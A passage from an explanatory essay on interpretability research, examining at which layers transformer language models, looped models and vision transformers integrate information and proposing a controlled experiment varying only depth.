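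The two peaks might come from separate processes, one that recognizes familiar pairs quickly and another that combines them in more detail. They might also come from a single representation that temporarily becomes harder for a linear probe to read. Bogdan didn't intervene on the layers, so we can't tell which peak the model uses. The large model is also wider and instruction-tuned, so its second peak may not be due to depth.

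The distance between the facts and the place where the probe reads them also affects which layer the information peaks in. When Bogdan added about 100 words of filler after the objects and read the activations at the last word, the information peaked in deeper layers, around layer 35 in the 70B model. The model had to carry the information further, although the relation itself was no harder to work out. Comparisons across model sizes therefore need the same prompts and reading position.

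### More depth without new weights

Looped models run the same weights several times, so their depth differs from their number of distinct layers. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* compares two of them with Qwen3.6-27B, an ordinary 64-layer model. In Qwen, concepts that appear in neither the prompt nor the reply are absent from the readout below layer 20 and common in layers 24–48. This band starts at about 38% of depth, as in Claude Sonnet 4.5.

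This match is the best lens evidence for a constant relative depth in large models, but it comes from only one pair of models. Gurnee and colleagues give the Claude band as percentages, not layer numbers. If Claude also has about 64 layers, we would expect the same match whether the computation takes a fixed number of layers or stretches with the model's depth.

Ouro-2.6B runs through its 48 layers four times, for a total of 192 steps. A band forms in each pass, at layers 24–40. If the band's location depended only on total depth, there should be just one band, starting at around step 73. In the last pass, layers inside the band averaged 22.3 active concept readings from the lens, compared with 16.6 for layers outside it, a modest difference.

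The extra passes are still useful. When Ouro is asked about the currency of the country shaped like a boot, it represents "boots" and "footwear" in the first pass and "Italy" from the second pass on. It settles on an answer to $47+38$ only in the fourth pass, but for an easy question about the Eiffel Tower it reaches "Paris" by the end of the first. Harder problems seem to take more passes, while the internal layout of each pass stays much the same.

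Interventions confirm that later passes rebuild the content. When the researchers replaced one concept with another, the answer changed to match in 38% of cases if they maintained the change throughout passes two to four, but in 21% if they made it only in the second pass. In many of the failures, the new answer rose after the second pass and then fell as later passes restored the original. Removing a single concept direction in the second pass never changed a correct answer, but removing ten left only 6 of 42 answers correct. The later passes can therefore restore a missing concept but not a large part of the representation.

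The training method probably explains why Ouro starts again in each pass. Its developers trained it to predict the next token at the end of every pass, so each pass has to turn its concepts into an output and the next has to turn that output back into concepts. Huginn, the other looped model, has no such requirement. It runs two initial layers, repeats a core of four layers 16 times, and finishes with two more layers. A concept computed in the second or third repetition stays readable through the last one, and the number of readable concepts stays nearly constant across most repetitions.

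During that plateau, Huginn keeps recomputing its concepts from the encoded input, which is fed back into every repetition, rather than storing a result. When the researchers replaced this input with one from a different prompt, the final answer changed to match the new prompt in all 30 tests, even when they made the swap as late as the twelfth repetition. An old concept fades within about two repetitions.

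The Huginn experiments also showed a problem with using lenses to compare models of different depths. Each lens could read only about two repetitions back from the layer it was fitted to. When the researchers used four widely spaced lenses, concepts seemed to accumulate with depth. This rise disappeared, leaving the plateau, when they fitted a lens to the end of every repetition so that each reading covered a similar distance.

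The averaged Jacobian also weakens with distance in ordinary transformers. Suppose a lens could read at most 40 layers back from the output in any model. The band would then seem to begin at layer 24 of a 64-layer model and layer 40 of an 80-layer one, even if both models formed their concepts at layer 10. The lens can still read "Italy" across 39 layers of Qwen3.6-27B, so 40 layers isn't a known limit. But *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* describes a modified lens by Blank and colleagues that reveals some concepts at earlier layers than the J-lens does, so at least some of the apparent delay comes from the J-lens itself. Comparing shallow and deep models fairly would require fitting lenses to intermediate layers as well as the output, and using readings taken over the same number of layers.

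## Comparing models that were trained differently

In July 2026, an independent researcher tested whether small language models have a workspace like the one in Claude. The test used two sizes of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, and three Qwen3 models, which Alibaba released in 2025. The researcher fitted a J-lens to each model on the same 100 Wikipedia documents and asked each model 90 two-hop questions. For every question a model got right, the researcher swapped the bridge entity for another to see whether the answer changed.

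| Model | Questions answered correctly | Bridge entity readable | Swap changed the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 124M | 7 of 90 | 5 of 7 | 0 of 7 |
| GPT-2 355M | 15 of 90 | 8 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 8 of 90 | 7 of 8 | 3 of 8 (38%) |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 28 of 90 | 14 of 28 | 11 of 28 (39%) |
| Qwen3 1.7B base | 37 of 90 | 26 of 37 | 18 of 37 (49%) |

The base model has had no instruction tuning, the further training that teaches a model to follow requests. It had the highest rate of changed answers, so the swaps can't depend on instruction tuning to work.

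Size is a poor explanation too. GPT-2 355M is almost three times as large as GPT-2 124M and answered twice as many questions, yet the swaps still had no effect. Qwen3 0.6B was hardly better at the questions than GPT-2 124M, but swaps worked on three of its eight answers. However, all the Qwen3 models are larger than both GPT-2 models, so the results also fit a sudden change between 355 and 600 million parameters. Testing the largest GPT-2, which has 1.5 billion parameters, would help rule this out.

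That leaves the training data, the architecture and the tokenizer, which all changed between 2019 and 2025. Two model families aren't enough to separate the effects of these changes. Neuronpedia's *jacobian lens*, an online tool for reading models' activations, now also covers Gemma, Llama and GPT-OSS models. But these are also recent, so they would help less than an old model of Qwen3's size.

The samples are also small. With eight questions, a rate of 38% has a 95% confidence interval of about 9% to 76%, while GPT-2's true rate could be as high as 15%. Pooling the Qwen3 models gives 32 changed answers out of 73, so chance alone probably doesn't explain the gap between the families. But each model's rate comes from a different set of questions, because there was no question that all five models answered correctly.

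### Does the lens fit GPT-2?

Swapping the bridge entity had no effect in GPT-2, even though the entity was readable in 13 of the model's 22 correct answers. GPT-2 may represent the entity but get the answer some other way. Or the lens may have the wrong directions for GPT-2, in which case a swap would fail even if the model relied on the entity. The lens's leading directions accounted for no more of GPT-2's activation variance than expected by chance, compared with about twice the chance level in Qwen3. This result fits either explanation.

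A separate attempt to reproduce the lens's advantages on GPT-2 makes a poor fit more plausible. On 60 prompts, the J-lens was worse than the logit lens at recovering the model's own next token at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 124M, and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 355M. That result alone is weak evidence, because the J-lens is also bad at this in Claude. But it was also worse at predicting the next five tokens, even though it is designed to account for effects on later tokens. Fitting it on 150 passages instead of 30 made almost no difference. Leaving out the first tokens of each passage improved the typical rank of the correct token in early layers from about 8,300 to 400, but the logit lens still did better at every layer.

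This replication didn't test whether the lens finds known intermediate concepts, which is what it does best in Claude. The logit lens also works unusually well on GPT-2, so it is a strong baseline there. We therefore can't conclude that GPT-2 has no workspace. A better test would patch the bridge entity without using the lens, for example with a direction averaged over many prompts that imply the same entity.

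A 12-layer model with the GPT-2 architecture can use intermediate results in its reasoning. Yao and colleagues trained one on artificial facts, and it answered four-hop questions, with changes to its bridge entities affecting its answers. This result makes training data a more likely explanation for the difference between GPT-2 and Qwen3, though a model trained on a single artificial task may develop circuits that ordinary text wouldn't produce.

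### More data and different data

The amount of training data may also change which layers are most useful. In *Scaling laws for language encoding models in fMRI*, Antonello, Vaidya and Huth (2023) used language models' activations to predict brain activity in three people, each recorded for about 20 hours. In OPT models, the best predictions came from layers about three-quarters of the way through. In LLaMA models, accuracy peaked in relatively early layers and then declined slowly. LLaMA's predictions were slightly better, and Antonello and colleagues suspect this is because it was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, compared with 180 billion for OPT.

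*Brain-Language Model Alignment* (López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025), a review of 25 brain-imaging studies, also connects the difference in layers to the training data. But the two families also have different tokenizers, MLPs and ways of encoding word order. Antonello and Cheng, whose work the review covers, avoid this problem by following models through training. They found that an early phase in which models compose more abstract representations shrinks into fewer layers as training continues. This supports the idea that more training moves the peak earlier, at least for the features that predict brain activity.

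Vision transformers seem to need a lot of training data to learn local attention in their lowest layers. Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, measured how far across an image each head attends. Some heads already covered most of the image in the lowest layers, and the average distance grew with depth. Raghu and colleagues (2021), in *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?*, found that the lowest layers contain both local and global heads when the model has enough training data. When they trained only on ImageNet, a dataset of about 1.3 million images, the lowest layers did not learn to attend locally.

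So more data made early mixing *less* global in these models. Local attention probably helps find edges and textures, but a transformer has to learn it, whereas a convolutional network has locality built in. *Are ViTs as global as we think* (2024) found a strong bias towards local processing in vision transformers after adjusting for the number of layers and their resolution. A few global heads in the early layers therefore don't show that the model has already combined information from across the image.

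The best evidence on the effect of the *kind* of training data comes from the synthetic languages of Doshi and colleagues, where training on mixed-language sentences moved the peak in similarity from near the end of the stack to the middle. We don't have an equally clean comparison of the natural text used to train GPT-2 and Qwen3.

### Predicting the next token or filling in blanks

GPT-2 and Qwen3 both learn by predicting the next token, so their training objective can't explain the difference between them. But the objective could matter when we compare other models. Protein language models, which treat a protein as a sentence of amino acid tokens, are useful here because some predict the next token and others fill in hidden tokens.

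In *From Words to Amino Acids*, Siji, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues (2026) measured how skipping each layer affects later layers in 26 protein models from seven families. In the models that predict the next token, early layers had large effects and late layers had small ones, much as in Llama. The other five families had two regions of layers with small effects, one near the start and one near the end. Siji and colleagues suggest that the early region may refine features at each position that affect other positions only in later layers.

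The test changes with the training objective, so the comparison can't establish that the objective creates the early weak region. For next-token models, the researchers measured the effect on later tokens, as Csordás and colleagues did. A model that reads in both directions has no later tokens in this sense, so they hid 15% of the tokens, skipped the layer at a random selection of positions, and measured the effect on the remaining hidden tokens. The model families also differ in training data, and Siji and colleagues decline to draw conclusions from comparisons between them.

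Models with similar objectives can have different profiles. Like ESM2, ESM3 learns by filling in hidden tokens, but its weakest layers are mainly at the start instead of the end. This may be because ESM3 also trains on protein structures and functions.

The same difficulty arises with images. *Teaching Matters* (2022) compared vision transformers trained with labels, by contrasting images, or by reconstructing hidden patches. Their attention differed most in the middle and late layers, and the best layer varied greatly with the model and the task. A statement such as "vision transformers integrate information in layer 6" is therefore incomplete without the training method and the task.

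### Where the normalisation goes

Each layer also rescales vectors to a standard size, a step called *layer normalisation* (LN). The original transformer rescaled the residual stream after adding a layer's output to it, which is known as Post-LN. Most recent language models use Pre-LN, which rescales only the copy of the stream that the layer reads. If $F$ is the attention or MLP part, then

$$\text{Post-LN: } h' = \text{LN}\big(h + F(h)\big), \qquad \text{Pre-LN: } h' = h + F\big(\text{LN}(h)\big).$$

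With Pre-LN, nothing shrinks the stream, so it tends to get longer and each new contribution is smaller relative to it. If a stream starts near zero and every layer adds a vector of length 1 at right angles to it, the stream has length 2 after four layers, and the next layer turns it by 27 degrees. After 64 layers it has length 8, and the next layer turns it by only 7 degrees. Sun and colleagues (2025) report in *The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models* that the stream's variance in real models grows exponentially with depth, much faster than in this example. They blame Pre-LN for nearly half the layers in popular models doing less than expected.

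Li, Yin and Liu (2024), in *Mix-LN*, trained two LLaMA-style models with 130 million parameters on the same data and objective, changing only the position of the normalisation. They then removed one layer at a time and measured accuracy on school science questions. In the Post-LN model, removing an early layer did little harm, while layers 9 to 11 were essential. In the Pre-LN model, removing almost any layer after the first made very little difference. Moving the normalisation therefore reversed which end of the network seemed unimportant.

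This doesn't help explain the GPT-2 result, because GPT-2 and Qwen3 both use Pre-LN. But BERT uses Post-LN, so it differs from GPT-style models in normalisation as well as objective. That affects how we interpret BERT's missing compression valley, for example.

Growth in the stream is also unlikely to be the only reason that late layers do little. In *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?*, Kapl, Angelis and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model with a correction that Sun and colleagues had designed to limit this growth. The corrected model's predictions settled at an earlier layer than an ordinary model's, so its late layers seemed to contribute even less.

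Kapl and colleagues got better results with a different training schedule. They started with a four-layer model and repeatedly inserted four more layers in the middle, copied from the layers around them, until the model reached its full depth. On a task that involved keeping track of variables, an ordinary model reached its final accuracy by layer 18, while the grown models' accuracy kept rising until the last layer. The grown models had almost the same prediction loss as the ordinary model, and the better of the two growing methods raised the score on maths word problems from 13.8% to 18.6%. Two models with the same final architecture and data, and almost the same loss, can therefore finish their computations at different depths.

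### Training after pretraining

Instruction tuning and similar methods usually change a model much less than its original training does. The Qwen3 results fit this, since the difference between 11 of 28 and 18 of 37 successful swaps could easily be due to chance. Hu and colleagues made a broader comparison using Qwen2.5 models that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on long solutions written by its reasoning model R1. The layer where updates switch from erasing features to strengthening them barely moved in the 14B model. In the 32B model, it was one layer earlier than in the base model on one task, four layers earlier on another, and unchanged on the third. In the 7B model, it was unchanged on two tasks and five layers later on the third.

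These models show no consistent shift towards deeper processing. Hu and colleagues conclude that the models reason better because they write out more steps, not because they do more within each forward pass. But sufficiently intensive and narrow post-training can change which layers a model uses. When Curth and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights of small models on family stories, information mixing spread over a much larger share of the layers.

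### Percentages, plateaus and borrowed lenses

Even if we knew how two models were trained, comparing them by percentage of depth could mislead us, because the percentage can fall while the number of layers rises. Muhtar, Song and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs*, counted 12 effective layers in a 12-layer model and 18 in a 32-layer one. The share fell from 100% to 56%, even though the deeper model had six more effective layers. Percentages also make small differences look large in shallow models. A difference of one layer is 8 percentage points of depth in GPT-2 124M and less than 4 in Qwen3 1.7B.

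Another common mistake is to report only the layer with the highest score. *From Edges to Depth* (Sanghavi, 2026) used probes to locate two kinds of information in a 12-layer vision transformer. Boundaries between objects were most readable at layers 5 and 6, and distance from the camera at layer 8. Sanghavi concludes that the model needs two or three extra layers to combine distance cues from across the image.

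| Layer | Average error in distance |
|---|---|
| 4 | 88.7 cm |
| 5 | 87.5 cm |
| 6 | 87.8 cm |
| 8 | 87.5 cm |
| 12 | 99.2 cm |

But distance was just as readable at layer 5 as at layer 8. The error changes by only a few millimetres between those layers, so another random seed could plausibly move the "peak" by three layers, or 25 points of depth. The results do show that distance information is available by about layer 5. It would be better to report the first layer that comes within a fixed margin of the best score, and how much that layer varies between runs.

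Sanghavi's interventions suggest another reason not to pick a single layer. When Sanghavi changed the distance information in a middle layer, 76% of the effect remained one layer later. When the change was made in an early layer, the remaining effect fell below 5% within two layers. The model seems to keep recomputing distance from other information, so the layer where distance is easiest to read may not be the only one that computes it.

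The method of measurement can also favour one model over another. A linear map from a wider model has more inputs, so it may predict brain activity better even if the model's representations are no better. López-Cardona and colleagues describe a study in which controlling for this reduced or reversed the apparent advantage of larger models.

Researchers comparing models with the J-lens can use one lens for all of them or fit a new one to each. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) used a lens fitted to the base version of OLMo-3-7B to read three later versions of the model. With a single lens, a concept could seem to disappear from a later version because the lens no longer fits. Fitting a new lens to each version avoids that problem, but then the lens changes along with the model. The safest approach is to do both and trust only the differences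 that appear with both.

*J-Lenses for Olmo 3 7B across training* provides some of the data for such a study, from 24 checkpoints of one model. For most checkpoints, though, it contains only the response to 32 random directions at layer 20. These responses can show whether the later layers' average effect is changing, but not where a workspace begins.

### Experiments that change only depth

Muhtar and colleagues came close to testing whether integration takes a fixed number of layers or more layers in deeper models. They trained models with 12, 16, 24 and 32 layers, kept the width and data the same, and searched for the best learning rate at each depth. They counted a layer as effective if replacing it with its best linear approximation raised the model's loss by more than 10%.

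| Layers | Effective layers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 12 | 100% |
| 16 | 13 | 81% |
| 24 | 15 | 63% |
| 32 | 18 | 56% |

Neither prediction fits well. A fixed count would give every model 12 effective layers, and perfect stretching would give the deepest model 32. Instead, its 20 extra layers added six effective ones. The paper's text gives the 12-layer model's share of effective layers as 75%, which doesn't match these figures, but the share falls with depth either way.

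However, the 10% threshold makes stretching hard to detect. If a deeper model splits one layer's work between two layers, replacing either might raise the loss by only 6%, and neither would count as effective. The table also doesn't show which layers were effective or what they did. The table is good evidence that individual layers do less in deeper models, but only weak evidence about where integration happens.

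Widening a model can have different effects from deepening it. In *Effective Does Not Mean Useful*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-2-style models and tested how well one attention head can replace another in the same layer. They removed a head, adjusted the strength of a second head, and measured how much of the damage this repaired. In a 12-layer model, the best replacement repaired 21% of the damage on average. Making the model 50% wider raised this to 25%, while making it 50% deeper left it at about 22%.

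Part of that difference comes from the number of candidates. The wider model has 18 heads per layer instead of 12, so a good replacement is easier to find. When the researchers limited each head to two candidates, the extra width and the extra depth had nearly the same effect.

In *The Impact of Depth on Compositional Generalization in Transformer Language Models*, Petty, van Steenkiste and colleagues (2023) kept the total number of parameters constant by making the MLPs narrower as they added layers. They did this at three sizes (41, 134 and 374 million parameters), trained each model five times, and tested whether the models could handle new combinations of familiar words and structures. Deeper models did better, but most of the benefit came from the first few layers. On one task, accuracy levelled off at four to six layers in all three sizes, and on two others it levelled off at two to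 four.

A constant threshold doesn't establish that models use a fixed number of layers, because it measures only how many they need. A 24-layer model might still spread the same work over many more. Petty and colleagues didn't look for the layers where the combining took place, but comparisons of location should copy one of their precautions. Because deeper models are generally better at predicting text, the researchers also compared models at checkpoints with equal prediction error. The deeper ones still generalized better.

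Researchers could use three Pythia models to get a rough idea of the separate effects of depth and width without training new ones, because all Pythia models were trained on the same data in the same order. Most of them differ in both depth and width, but Pythia-1B and Pythia-1.4B share a width of 2,048 and have 16 and 24 layers respectively. That comparison is imperfect because their attention heads also differ in number and size. Pythia-410M and Pythia-1.4B both have 24 layers but differ in width.

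Other recent experiments vary depth over a much wider range but report only how well the models predict text. They are still relevant, since a deep model may have idle layers simply because it was hard to train. Fahim and Karim (2026), in *The Depth Delusion*, found that a 64-layer model had about 13% higher perplexity than a 32-layer model of similar size. In *LayerRoPE* (2026), an ordinary Pre-LN model stopped improving after 256 layers, while a Post-LN model failed to train at 192. Chen and Wei (2026), in *Post-LayerNorm Is Back*, changed the residual connection in a Post-LN model and successfully trained it with more than 1,000 layers. The depth at which extra layers stop helping therefore depends on the training method, and the depth at which models integrate information could too.

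### A fairer comparison

To find out why GPT-2 and Qwen3 behave differently, one could train both architectures at the same depth and width, on text from 2019 and on recent text, with each tokenizer. That makes eight models per random seed. If swaps work only in the models trained on recent text, regardless of architecture and tokenizer, the data is responsible. *Beyond Depth Truncation* (2026) recommends the same approach for a different question about looped models, after comparing models that differed in size, tokenizer, data and training recipe.

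Testing the effect of depth needs another set of models, with 12, 24 and 48 layers. All should have the same width (say 1,024), number of attention heads, tokenizer, normalisation, training data and data order. Each depth should use its own best learning rate, since a shared rate could handicap the deepest model.

Extra layers also add parameters, so the experiment should have two versions. In one, every layer has the same shape and deeper models are larger. In the other, the MLPs shrink as layers are added, to keep the total number of parameters constant. A layer has roughly $4d^2 + 2d\,m$ parameters, where $d$ is the width of the stream and $m$ is the width of the MLP. With $d = 1{,}024$, MLP widths of 10,240, 4,096 and 1,024 give the models with 12, 24 and 48 layers about 300 million parameters each in their layers. The MLPs in the 48-layer model are then as wide as the stream, and they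 should not be narrower, because Petty and colleagues found that performance starts to fall below that width.

The two versions share the 24-layer model, so there are five designs. Training each with five seeds would produce 25 models. If the onset of integration varies by about two layers between seeds, the average for each design would be accurate to within about one layer. The researchers should choose the test questions and measures before they evaluate any of the models, as He and Wu did for their main models.

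The training text should include a set of artificial facts, each of which also appears as the second step of some two-hop questions, so that every model has a chance to learn the same material. The tests should then use only new questions that all the models answer correctly. They should include at least one measure for each meaning of integration:

- For token mixing, use pairs of descriptions that end in the same word, such as "the animal that makes honey" and "the animal that steals honey". The vectors at "honey" start out identical, so patching one into the other has no effect until attention has brought in the rest of the description. The onset is the first layer where the patch changes the answer.
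- For joint computation, find where the connected components are strongest, using both blocks of six layers and blocks that cover a quarter of the network. Blocks of six alone would cover half of the shallowest model and an eighth of the deepest.
- For broadcast, replace the average direction for "bee" with the one for "bear" and find the first layer where the answers to several different questions change to match.

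None of these measures requires a J-lens, but researchers could fit one to each model to check whether it gives the same onset as the interventions.

If the onset is at layer 9 in the 24-layer model, these are the predictions for the other models. The mixed rule is the earlier example, in which three layers stay fixed and the rest stretch.

| Layers in the model | Fixed count | Stretching | Mixed rule |
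|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 9 | 4.5 | 6 |
| 24 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| 48 | 9 | 18 | 15 |

The 48-layer model is the most informative, because an onset near layer 9 would favour a fixed count and one near layer 18 would favour stretching. The 12-layer model is less informative about a fixed count, because it may have to finish integrating early to leave layers for producing the output. If the onset moves only when the deeper models are also larger, the number of parameters is probably responsible. If token mixing stays near layer 9 while broadcast moves to layer 18, the fixed count would be right for token mixing and stretching would be right for broadcast.
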